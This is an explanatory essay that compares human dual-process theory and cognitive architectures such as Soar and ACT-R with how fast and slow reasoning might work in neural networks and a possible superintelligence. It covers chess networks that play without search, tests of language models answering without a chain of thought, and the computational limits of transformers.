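# Human cognitive architectures as models for how a superintelligent system might reason

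## Dual-process theory, cognitive architectures and the argument by analogy

A cognitive architecture is the set of fixed parts of a mind (its memories, its attention, its ways of choosing actions) and the rules by which they interact. Psychologists model the human one to explain how people reason, remember and make mistakes. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed from such models since the early decades of the field, and some writers now use them to picture the design and reasoning of a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The best known account they borrow is dual-process theory, a family of theories that divide human thinking into fast, automatic processing and slow processing that uses working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates what they are currently thinking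 about.

The argument from the human mind to a superintelligence is an analogy. People combine quick recognition with slow reasoning. Some AI systems combine a fast component, which answers in one learned step, with a slow component, which takes further steps to search, simulate or check. So a far more capable system might have the same two parts, and might reason in ways a psychologist would recognise. The strength of this argument depends on what dual-process theory claims about people, which psychologists dispute, and on how closely an AI system must resemble the human mind for the argument to hold.

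### Origins of the theory

Writers distinguished two kinds of thought long before anyone ran experiments on them. *The Unity of Higher Cognition* (Sorensen, 2016) cites the early example of Freud, who separated unconscious, associative "primary" processes from conscious, logical "secondary" ones. The modern theory of reasoning began with a 1975 paper by the British psychologists Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans. One of Wason's puzzles shows why they proposed two processes.

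In one reasoning task, participants see four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must name the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The right answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 breaks the rule. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) reports that about 10% of people choose those two. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, the symbols the rule mentions. When asked why, they appeal to the logic of the task, not to the match between their cards and the rule. The choice and the explanation therefore seem to come from different processes.

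By the late 1990s psychologists had produced a dozen or so theories along these lines, often without reading each other's work. In 1999 Keith Stanovich, a Canadian psychologist, brought them together and gave their two halves the deliberately neutral labels "System 1" and "System 2". According to Mugg's *How Many Minds Do We Need?* (2015), Stanovich wanted a middle position between researchers who took the errors in reasoning experiments as proof of human irrationality and those who held that people are basically rational. He and his colleague Richard West pointed out that both sides had neglected the people who answered correctly. On nearly all these tasks, some people give the textbook answer, and they tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) later introduced the two labels to general readers.

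The standard example is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Nearly everyone who is new to the puzzle thinks first of 10 cents. That is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05. The problem is useful because most adults who get it wrong could easily do this arithmetic, but they accept 10 cents without checking it.

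Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman favour a version of the theory in which fast processing supplies a default answer that slow processing may then replace. Evans named this "default-interventionist". The psychologist Steven Sloman proposed instead that both kinds of processing start together and compete. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast answer would then have to wait for the slow one before the two could conflict, and that working memory is too limited for people to use it on every question.

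### From systems to types

The labels "System 1" and "System 2" became widely used, but their inventor came to regret them. Evans and Stanovich give several reasons for dropping both. "System 1" implies a single system, whereas the fast processes include face recognition, emotional reactions, conditioned habits and skills practised until they are automatic. These need not share any mechanisms. The numbering also implies that exactly two systems underlie the two kinds of processing, which is a stronger claim than most theorists want to make. Evans and Stanovich therefore returned to the older terms, Type 1 and Type 2 processing, which commit them to two kinds of process but leave open how many systems carry out each.

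Their second change matters more for any comparison with machines. Earlier authors had published long lists of paired attributes, such as fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, and associative and rule-based. In his 2008 review, Evans remarked on how consistent these lists were across theories. Readers took each list as a definition. Evans and Stanovich split the attributes into defining features, which a process must have to belong to the type, and correlates, which often accompany the defining features but need not.

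| Feature | Type 1 | Type 2 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Not needed | Needed | Defining |
| Mode of operation | Autonomous: runs whenever its trigger appears | Cognitive decoupling and mental simulation | Defining |
| Speed | Fast | Slow | Correlate |
| Capacity | High, parallel | Limited, serial | Correlate |
| Control | Automatic | Controlled | Correlate |
| Awareness | Unconscious | Conscious | Correlate |
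| Answers in experiments | Often biased | Often correct | Correlate |
| Link with measured ability | Weak | Strong | Correlate |

Cognitive decoupling is the ability to copy a mental representation and work on the copy without changing the original. Kaj Sotala's essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* gives the example of someone who sees an apple in a tree and imagines knocking it down with a stone, without believing that the real apple has fallen. All hypothetical thought depends on this separation. To check the first answer in the bat-and-ball problem, a person supposes that the ball costs 10 cents, works out what the pair would then cost, and rejects the supposition when the total is wrong. Working memory has to hold the supposition during the calculation, which is why Evans's emphasis on working memory and Stanovich's on decoupling complement each other.

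Speed and correctness only correlate with the type of processing. Type 2 processing can be quick and careless, and it can also be slow and still reach a wrong conclusion because the person used the wrong rule in working memory. Type 1 processing gives good answers where long practice has tuned it to reliable cues. Evans and Stanovich call such environments benign. They call environments hostile when useful cues are missing or when other people, such as advertisers, arrange the cues for their own profit. Reasoning experiments mostly use puzzles designed to set the two types against each other, so they make Type 1 look worse than it is.

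### Whether the features occur together

Critics had attacked the lists well before 2013. Keren and Schul, in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), questioned both the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) summarized the case in three complaints: the supposed dichotomies, such as fast versus slow, are matters of degree; the features do not consistently occur together; and nobody has shown that one system can be isolated from the other. To illustrate the second complaint, they noted that six two-way features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, while a strict two-system theory permits only two.

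In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh made the same point about four features. Psychologists commonly describe one kind of process as intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient, and the other kind as the reverse on all four. Melnikoff and Bargh argued that nobody had ever measured whether these properties go together, and that everyday cases suggest they do not. A skilled typist strikes the keys without attending to them, yet never starts typing without meaning to. Even the bat-and-ball problem counts against the typology. The process looks automatic, because people cannot stop 10 cents from coming to mind and no experimenter has found a way to make the first answer 8 cents or 13 cents. But it is also intentional, because the answer comes only to someone who is trying to solve the problem. Sorensen adds a case from the philosopher Richard Samuels. Adults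 judge the size of Arabic numerals in about a fifth of a second, even when doing so interferes with another task, although written numerals are too recent for evolution to have built a system for them.

Evans and Stanovich concede nearly all of this but deny that it damages their theory. They say no theorist ever claimed that all the features must occur together. In their view, a theory of two types needs only one property that every Type 2 process has and every Type 1 process lacks, and they propose dependence on working memory, with the decoupling it supports. In 2018, Gordon Pennycook, Wim De Neys and three colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, repeated this defence against Melnikoff and Bargh and added that a theory could rest on a single dichotomy. Melnikoff and Bargh replied in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else predicts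 nothing, so an account based on it is not a theory. They also quoted their opponents' papers, which repeatedly describe Type 1 processes as fast, effortless and unconscious.

The rejoinder is a much weaker objection to the 2013 position than to the 2018 wording, because the definition does yield predictions. If some answers depend on working memory and others do not, occupying a person's working memory with a second task should impair only the answers that depend on it. Psychologists have tested this with belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In experiments by Evans and colleagues, 71% of participants accepted as valid an invalid argument for the believable conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10% accepted an equally invalid argument for the absurd conclusion that some millionaires are not rich. When later experimenters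 imposed time pressure or a memory load, logical accuracy fell and belief bias grew. If these constraints had only made the task harder, people should have guessed more, and random guessing would have reduced both bias and accuracy.

Evans and Stanovich cite two more kinds of evidence. Brain imaging finds different regions active when people answer by logic and when they answer by belief, though few such studies existed when Evans and Stanovich wrote. Intelligence test scores also correlate with correct answers on tasks that require overriding an intuition, but the correlation largely disappears when familiar content makes the right answer easy to see.

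None of this shows that there must be two types of reasoning. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer hold that people have a single rule-following process that falls back on less demanding rules when circumstances block the more demanding ones. Mugg compares the mind to a mixing board, with one reasoning system and a separate slider for each property. *Only One?*, a 2013 commentary, argued that the default-interventionist model already resembles the single-process account it opposes. More recently, De Neys, a longtime contributor to the dual-process side, has challenged one of its working assumptions. His *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* rejects the idea that certain answers, such as the logically correct ones, are available only to deliberation. A reply to him, *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, concludes that the approach is useful but does not accurately describe behaviour.

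The theory's defenders still usually cite the 2013 paper, which Social Science Space (2024) reports was the second-most cited article published in a Sage journal in 2013. It seems that the long list no longer works as a definition, that a distinction based on working memory and decoupling has decent experimental support, and that psychologists have not settled whether this distinction marks two kinds of process or two ends of a single kind.

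That leaves little reason to sort machines by speed, but people still do. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, can produce a chain of thought (intermediate text before an answer), and take from half a second to five seconds where a specialised classifier takes 10 to 70 milliseconds. Slow, serial output is only a correlate of System 2 thinking. A language model that recites a memorised poem also works slowly and serially, but nothing in the recital resembles hypothetical thinking. The chain of thought is a better candidate for System 2 thinking, since a model could use it to hold a supposition and test it. Whether a given model does so has to be tested by experiment, because its speed doesn't settle the question.

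### From two types to an architecture

Dual-process theory distinguishes two kinds of processing but leaves most of the mechanism unspecified, including what puts a thought into working memory and what decides which step comes next. Sotala's essay gives a partial answer, which is that Type 2 reasoning consists largely of Type 1 steps, with working memory carrying the result of each to the next. To multiply 17 by 24, a person might see at once that 10 times 24 is 240, remember that number while finding 7 times 24, and then add the two. Each step is close to automatic, but keeping the original problem in mind and choosing the next step require something more. Evans takes a similar view in a passage Sotala quotes, describing Type 2 systems as "ad hoc committees" that some rapid, preconscious process assembles for one problem and then disbands.

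A cognitive architecture, as Sorensen explains, describes the mind at the level of memories and control and leaves aside brain parts such as the cerebellum. AI researchers and psychologists have written several architectures as working computer programs. Two of the most influential are Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, and ACT-R, the work of the psychologist John Anderson. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) list both among the projects whose builders meant to replicate at least some aspects of human-level intelligence, not just move towards it.

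Soar keeps its current situation in working memory and its long-term knowledge of what to do in a large set of if-then rules. It works in repeated cycles. Suppose a programmer gives it the bat-and-ball problem and two rules, one that proposes subtracting $1 from $1.10 whenever a total and a difference appear, and another that proposes writing an equation.

1. The two prices enter working memory.
2. Every rule whose conditions match fires at once. Here the two rules propose two operators, which is Soar's term for a possible next step, and other rules may add preferences between them.
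3. A fixed decision procedure compares the preferences and selects one operator. If one of them clearly wins, Soar applies it, working memory changes, and the next cycle begins.
4. If the preferences leave a tie, Soar has reached an impasse. It opens a substate, a separate workspace with the goal of breaking the tie, and there it can try each operator on a copy of the problem. With rules for checking, it finds that 10 cents leads to a total of $1.20 and that the equation leads to $1.10.
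5. The substate returns a preference for the equation, and the main cycle continues. Soar can also store the result as a new rule, so that the same tie does not arise again.

Soar closely resembles dual-process theory in places. Its rules fire whenever they match, so they are autonomous, which is the defining feature of Type 1 processing. A substate that works on a copy is a simple mechanical version of cognitive decoupling. But the programmer has only one kind of rule and one cycle. The slow reasoning in step 4 uses the same machinery as the fast response in step 3, though it happens in a different place and is started by something different. People who defend two types of processing and people who defend a single system could therefore both cite Soar as an example.

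ACT-R puts tighter limits on its parts to match human data. Separate modules handle vision, memory, movement and goals, and each passes on information through a buffer that holds a single item. Only one rule fires at a time, taking about 50 milliseconds of simulated time. A modeller can therefore predict how long a person will need for a task by adding up its steps, then compare the prediction with times measured in the laboratory. Global workspace theory instead centres on a shared store through which specialised parts of the mind broadcast to each other.

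### Three forms of superintelligence

A system could be far more capable than people in several ways, and the human model does not suit them all equally well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the word its usual definition, distinguished three forms, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on problems that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, though it need not be faster or better at the things they can do. Bostrom compares this difference in quality to the gap between humans and other animals.

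He thought that the three forms are directly good at different things but could eventually reach the same capabilities, because each could build the others. He was also confident that machines could far surpass people, partly because electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. The reading guide raises a doubt about the collective form. Dividing a task requires extra communication, and companies and governments react slowly compared with the people in them, so a single fast mind might do anything a comparable group can, and at least as well.

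The human model fits speed superintelligence best. A faithful simulation of a human brain running a thousand times faster would, by construction, have human working memory and intuitions. A psychologist's account of human errors might describe its errors fairly well, though it would make them a thousand times as often. The model fits a collective less well, because a group of human-like minds, such as a government ministry, could lack human-like working memory as a whole.

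Dual-process theory is harder to apply to quality superintelligence. Evans and Stanovich hold that cognitive decoupling is what most separates people from other animals, which they think have a very limited capacity for simulation. Combined with Bostrom's comparison, this suggests that a quality superintelligence might have some further ability that is as far beyond decoupling as decoupling is beyond conditioning. Dual-process theory may have no place for that ability, just as even a good account of animal learning would have no place for hypothetical thought. This is speculation, and a quality superintelligence might just as well have the familiar two-part design with a much larger working memory. We cannot tell from human psychology which of the two it would be.

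### Function, structure and behaviour

Arguments from human minds to machine minds often shift between three claims of very different strength, each of which needs its own evidence. The first, an analogy of function, is that the machine must do the same jobs as the mind. The second, an analogy of structure, adds that the machine has the same parts, connected in the same way. The third and strongest, an analogy of behaviour, is that the machine acts as people do and makes the same mistakes.

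The evidence for an analogy of function comes from analysing the problem. Any reasoner with finite time, biological or artificial, benefits from answering familiar questions with little effort and from being able to put more effort into unfamiliar ones. An engineer can test this claim by removing a system's slow component, or limiting the steps it can take, and seeing which tasks the system can no longer do. If performance collapses on hard, novel problems but survives on routine ones, the slow component was doing the job that Type 2 processing does in people. Because the claim is modest, it is the most likely to hold for a superintelligence, but it also predicts the least, giving no reason to expect a small working memory or any particular mistake.

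Good performance is not enough to establish how a system is structured, because different machinery can do the same job. Dietrich and colleagues blame early AI researchers for overlooking this. Many of those researchers began their careers when behaviourism was at its height, and a behaviourist needs only a description of what a system should do. "Emulation is not explanation", Dietrich and colleagues write, noting that artificial neural networks bear only an abstract resemblance to networks of living neurons. The methods Evans and Stanovich apply to people suggest what better evidence would look like. An experimenter would have to disrupt the fast or the slow component while leaving the other intact, find different internal activity when each is at work, and show that across many systems the slow component's capacity predicts success on some tasks and not on others.

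Such tests are easier to run on machines than on people in one respect, because researchers can inspect and alter a network directly. But a machine can also pass them more easily without resembling human reasoning. When engineers add a search procedure to a neural network, the system has two parts by design, which shows little about whether the parts divide the work as they do in a person. Whether a single trained network has two such parts at all is an open question. The analogy also depends on a claim that psychologists dispute. If Mugg is right that people have one reasoning system with many settings, a machine with two separate components differs from a human mind in the very respect in which they were supposed to be alike.

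Every limited system makes mistakes, so behavioural evidence that a machine reasons like people has to be more specific. The machine should give the same wrong answer as people (10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem, say, rather than 8), at roughly the same rate and under the same conditions, and stop when those conditions change. The problems must also be new. A language model may have met the bat-and-ball problem many times in its training text, often with the solution attached, so a right or wrong answer might be a memory of what people wrote. Even a machine that closely matched people's reasoning errors would not necessarily share their motives. Dietrich and colleagues complain that writers on AI keep confusing human intelligence with the rest of human psychology, and they observe that in deep learning systems the motivation lies largely with the people who train and use them.

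## Fast recognition in experts and neural networks

Skilled people depend on fast thinking for most of what they do well. The classic evidence comes from a 1973 chess study in which the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from a real game, a master put back far more pieces than a beginner. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, almost all of this advantage disappeared, so the master can't simply have had a better memory. Chase and Simon proposed that he saw the board in chunks, familiar groups of pieces that each take up one place in working memory. A castled king with its rook and pawns might be one item for a master and five for a beginner. They also thought chunks bring plausible moves to mind, which would explain how a strong player finds a good move at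 a glance.

In 2004 another psychologist, Bruce Burns, used blitz tournament results to estimate how much of chess skill depends on fast processes. Blitz players have about five minutes for a whole game, which leaves little time to calculate ahead. Burns found that blitz results accounted for a large part of the variation in players' ordinary ratings, so the players who are better with hours to think are mostly also better with seconds. This suggests that fast processes explain much of the difference between strong and weak players. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the moves, because everyone could play worse in blitz and still finish in the same order. Strong players may also just calculate faster.

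### Recognition-primed decisions

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) uses a more general account of expertise, the psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, as a starting point for thinking about machines. An experienced firefighter who recognises a garage fire as typical knows which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what should happen next and how crews usually respond. If nothing looks odd, the firefighter responds in the usual way without weighing alternatives. Novices are more likely to compare options carefully, but they often do badly because they don't know which facts matter.

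Experts need mental simulation when a situation is unfamiliar. A firefighter might imagine attaching a rescue harness at different points on a trapped person's body and consider whether each attachment would put too much force on the person. This is Type 2 work, but the expert draws on the same stock of patterns to recognize what is worth simulating.

Recognition can also warn an expert that a situation does not fit. Sotala retells Klein's story of a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire in a one-storey house. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for a small fire, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed as soon as they had left. The fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He could not say why he had given the order and at first put it down to extrasensory perception. The story is a good illustration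 but weak evidence that such feelings are reliable, because false alarms are rarely retold.

### When intuition deserves trust

Klein studied experts whose intuitions were good, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on intuitions that were wrong. In 2009 they published a joint paper on when to trust an expert's intuition. According to Sotala, they agreed on these conditions:

1. The environment must be regular, or in their term "high-validity". There must be stable relationships between cues that people can identify and the events that follow, or between cues and the results of possible actions.
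2. The expert must have had a proper chance to learn those relationships, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

Kahneman and Klein judged that medicine and firefighting have fairly high validity, and that long-term political forecasting and predicting the price of individual stocks have practically none. An environment can be valid and still uncertain. In poker, for example, good players lose many hands, but better moves raise the chance of winning.

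An earlier list by the psychologist James Shanteau fits these conditions well. He classed weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges as experts who perform well, and parole officers, court judges and intelligence analysts as experts who perform badly. A forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether it rained, while an intelligence analyst may face a different question each time and never find out the answer.

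The two conditions can also apply to machines. Training examples can serve as practice, and their correct answers as feedback, so the conditions should roughly predict where a machine's fast component will be reliable. They also suggest that it will be least reliable in situations its training hardly covered, as amateurs have shown by beating superhuman Go programs with odd strategies.

### One forward pass

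The machine counterpart of recognition is the forward pass, a single run of a neural network from input to output. The network represents its input, such as a chess position, as lists of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using weights set during training, and passes the results to the next. Later layers can therefore respond to combinations of the features that earlier layers detect. The last layer scores the possible answers. The network learns its features during training, without anyone writing them by hand. A training algorithm compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over a very large number of examples.

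In a standard neural network, a forward pass goes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. A firefighter who finds a fire strange can stop and think about it, but a network limited to one pass has to answer with whatever its layers have computed.

Sotala thinks a learning machine should develop roughly the same representations as human experts, as well as performing the same function, because experts learn the smallest set of cues that tells them what to do, and he considers this close to the best possible solution. One of his examples seems to count against this. Researchers predicted people's private traits from the pages they "liked" on Facebook, and one useful cue was that men who liked "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" were more likely to be heterosexual. A human expert is unlikely to have looked for that cue. People can attend to so little at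 once that they need a few strong cues, whereas a machine can add up thousands of weak ones. A machine could therefore perform expert recognition very well using features unfamiliar to human experts.

### Chess without search

In chess, researchers can measure the fast component by itself. Chess engines normally combine a fast evaluation of positions with tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) left out the search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these roughly 15 billion estimates. Stockfish had used search to produce them, but the transformer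 had to predict each one in a single pass.

The network makes one forward pass for each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. No part of the program explicitly works out how the opponent might reply. The largest version reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, getting every move in the sequence right. Memorised positions can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

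The network's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: people resign lost games while programs play on, the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Playing on matters because the network was bad at finishing games. It had no record of its earlier moves, and in a winning position several moves might all score close to 100%, so it could switch between plans and sometimes failed to win. The researchers fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves once all of them scored above 99%. The claim that the network plays without search therefore needs a small qualification, because Stockfish is a search engine and helped finish some games that were already won.

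The same study shows how much search improves two other programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against themselves. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs and cannot be compared with ratings from games against people.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | Not tested |

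Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game. Leela is rated 440 points higher with search than without it, so with search it should take about 93% of the points against the version without. Leela plays extremely good chess by human standards through recognition alone, and search still improves its play a great deal. Ruoss and colleagues couldn't fully close the gap to Stockfish either, and they don't know whether a larger network would.

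Some of what happens inside the network may not be recognition. Among small networks of the same total size, those with 8 or more layers solved around 80% of a set of puzzles, while those with 2 or 4 layers solved about half. This may be because a deeper network can carry out several steps of a calculation in one pass, with each layer building on the last.

### Answers without a chain of thought

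Language models can be tested similarly by forbidding chain of thought and requiring an immediate answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes such a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model was instructed to give its final answer as the first token of its reply, and the usage records showed no hidden reasoning. Astra solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems this way, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

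The test also produced a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The analysts fitted a curve of the form

*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* ln *t* + *b*)))

to the success rate *p* on tasks that take people a time *t*, and found the *t* at which *p* is one half. GPT-5.5's horizon on short-answer questions was 3 minutes. Astra's is hard to pin down because it got at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks, leaving too few difficult tasks to show where it begins to fail. A direct fit to the short-answer benchmarks gave 150 minutes. When the analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, the estimate dropped to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour.

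Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, and they note that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. I would put more weight on the raw scores, since the horizon depends heavily on tasks that nobody ran. The horizon also varies by subject, from 15 seconds for the number puzzle KenKen to well over an hour for some monitoring tasks. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% reduces the 19-minute estimate to about a minute and a half. Still, the increase looks real. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks, and earlier work with the same tasks had predicted a horizon of just over 7 minutes by 2028.

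People use Type 2 processing to solve a mathematics problem that takes them 20 minutes. If a network can answer such a problem without writing anything down, its fast component does work that people can do only slowly. The network may partly be recognizing familiar types of problem, and some of the problems may have been in its training data. But Astra also answered every question in a test that required chains of up to ten lookups, each starting from the previous result, and this looks more like a series of steps inside the network than like recognition.

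A further experiment makes the boundary between fast and slow less clear. When the analysts added the numbers 1 to 500 to the end of each mathematics question, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers are irrelevant to the problem, but the network processes every token in its input, so extra tokens let it do more computation before it answers. Banning the chain of thought therefore removes the written reasoning but may leave some of the extra computation.

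### Whether fast output has to be crude

Some people on AI forums have argued that language models resemble Type 1 processing but that their first answers need not be rough drafts. People who make this comparison often assume that a model's first answer is like the first thing a person would say. However, language models learn from finished text. A team may have spent weeks drafting and correcting a report, but the training data usually contains only the final version, and training rewards the model for predicting that version directly. A sufficiently large model might therefore learn to write, quickly and routinely, flawless, well-edited text that would take a team of typical people days or weeks to produce.

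I find this convincing as a warning against equating speed with low quality. In chess, a network without search beats nearly all human players, even when they have time to think. The argument is weaker as a prediction about difficult intellectual work. A long report takes thousands of forward passes, one for each token, and the model can use what it has already written, so it doesn't produce the report in one fast step. Finished text also contains facts that people had to discover through research. A model can learn the style of a paper that reports an experimental result without being able to work out the result, and it may then write a polished paragraph around a wrong number. To predict the number, it would need an accurate model of the thing the experiment measured. Larger networks may learn more of these models, but how many is an empirical question, and we can't answer it from a horizon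 of minutes on single answers.

### Domains that now look unpredictable

Sotala argues that a machine able to find subtler patterns than people can might also make new subjects predictable, because whether an environment counts as regular depends partly on the observer. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork when forecasters had almost no objective cues, and became much more reliable once meteorologists could use theory to decide what to measure.

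His main candidate is the behaviour of individual people. A program that used little data and not much intelligence generated personality profiles from Facebook likes, and these were slightly more accurate than profiles by the person's own friends. This supports part of his case by showing that people miss useful cues. But a personality trait is fairly stable and already exists when the program predicts it. Predicting what someone will do next year is harder, because much of what will influence the decision hasn't happened yet.

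Chaotic systems set a firmer limit. In a chaotic system, small errors in measurement grow roughly exponentially. If the initial error is ε₀ and it grows as ε₀e^(λ*t*), a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size ε₁, at time

*T* = (1/λ) ln(ε₁/ε₀).

The length of a reliable forecast grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision extends the forecast by the same amount. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise add only about 20 days. Better recognition can help a forecaster use the available measurements, but it can't supply information that nobody measured.

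Kahneman and Klein thought that large-scale history has the same problem. They asked how anyone could have forecast the twentieth century when it would have gone very differently if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but replies that people may be nowhere near them. In a later forecasting tournament, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. He adds that the consequences of a surprise are often easier to predict than the surprise itself. Even if nobody foresees a terrorist attack, a forecaster who understands how governments behave can predict a lot about the response.

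Even where useful patterns exist, a machine needs feedback to learn them. Sotala points out that it could get much of this feedback from records, by predicting the next move in an old chess game or the next reply in an online conversation and then checking the prediction against the record. This should work for things people do millions of times, but there are far fewer wars and financial crises to learn from, and each happens under conditions that won't recur exactly.

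## Slow reasoning in people and machines

Most adults know at once that 2 + 2 is 4, but very few know at once what 17 × 24 is. Kahneman used these two problems to illustrate fast and slow thinking. Written out in full, the second one shows what Sotala means by fast steps held together by working memory:

1. No answer comes to mind, so the person splits 17 into 10 and 7.
2. 10 × 24 = 240 comes almost automatically. The person keeps 240 in mind and remembers that 7 × 24 is still to do.
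3. 7 × 24 doesn't come automatically, so the person splits it again. 7 × 20 = 140 and 7 × 4 = 28 are both familiar, and they add up to 168.
4. Adding 168 to the stored 240 gives 408.

None of the multiplications is difficult. The hardest moment is in step 3, when the person has to remember 240 and 140 while calculating 28.

Sotala's essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* takes this account of arithmetic from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and extends it to slow reasoning in general. Sotala applies it to the first ten examples of effortful thinking in Kahneman's book, such as counting how often the letter *a* occurs on a page. A person's attention moves along the text, an automatic comparison picks out each *a*, and a counter in working memory goes up by one. Only the memory and the rules for directing attention are specific to Type 2 processing. Sotala says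 he doesn't know exactly what happens when someone searches their memory to identify a surprising sound. His breakdowns rest on introspection, so they make the claim plausible but don't show that the brain works this way.

### Following the wrong rule

If Sotala is right, people have no separate faculty of logic that takes over when intuition fails. Their slow reasoning can only be as good as its steps and the rules that connect them, and those rules can be wrong. Sotala's essay gives the example of someone who learns to replace the answer 4 with 5 whenever they think of 2 + 2. They would get the wrong answer every time, even though they followed the rule slowly and deliberately.

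Correcting an intuition takes more than time. People asked how popular a president will be in six months tend to answer an easier question, how popular the president is now. To avoid this, they must recognise that the question makes this substitution tempting, know a better way to answer it, and have learned to use that method when they notice the problem. The first step is itself fast recognition. For some questions, nobody knows a better method. People asked how happy they are with their lives often report their current mood, but there is no agreed way to work out the right answer.

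Language models show a similar weakness. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how strongly different sources influenced four models, with and without reasoning before the answer. Sources with specious numbers influenced the models about as much as sound sources did, while sources with specious methods had almost no influence. Reasoning didn't remove the blind spot for numbers in any of the four models. It gave them room to check the figures, but extra steps help little if nothing prompts the right check.

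### Written steps as memory and computation

A transformer with *L* layers can carry out at most about *L* operations in sequence during a forward pass, because every pass goes through the same layers. A longer input lets it do more operations in parallel, but not more in sequence.

A model can get around this limit by writing tokens, because each token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. A model that writes *T* tokens makes *T* passes in sequence, and each pass can use the results of earlier ones. The text also stores those results, so a model that writes "10 × 24 = 240" can look up 240 later, much as a person keeps the number in working memory.

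He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *Ceiling of a Task*. Their main task amounts to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations. The order of the rotations matters, and no known shortcut lets a shallow network skip the orientations in between. They trained small transformers on the task from scratch. Without a chain of thought, a 2-layer network could follow about 8 rotations, a 4-layer network about 30, and an 8-layer network about 110. Networks that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were right every time, even on the longest sequences of 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written steps with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

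This helps explain why 500 irrelevant numbers improved GPT-6 Astra's immediate answers to mathematics questions. Filler gives a network more room for parallel calculations, but filler can't carry a result from one pass to the next. Astra's success with chains of ten lookups is also consistent with the limit, since a deep enough network can fit ten lookups into one pass.

### What a chain of thought makes possible

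Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what transformers can compute with different numbers of written steps. The answer depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, *n*.

| Written steps | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
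| Proportional to log *n* | About 10 | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to *n* | About 1,000 | Any process that reads the input in order and tracks which of a fixed set of states it is in |
| Polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² | About 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

The rotation task belongs in the third row because the object is always in one of 60 states. Deciding whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets is beyond the first two rows, but *n*² steps are enough.

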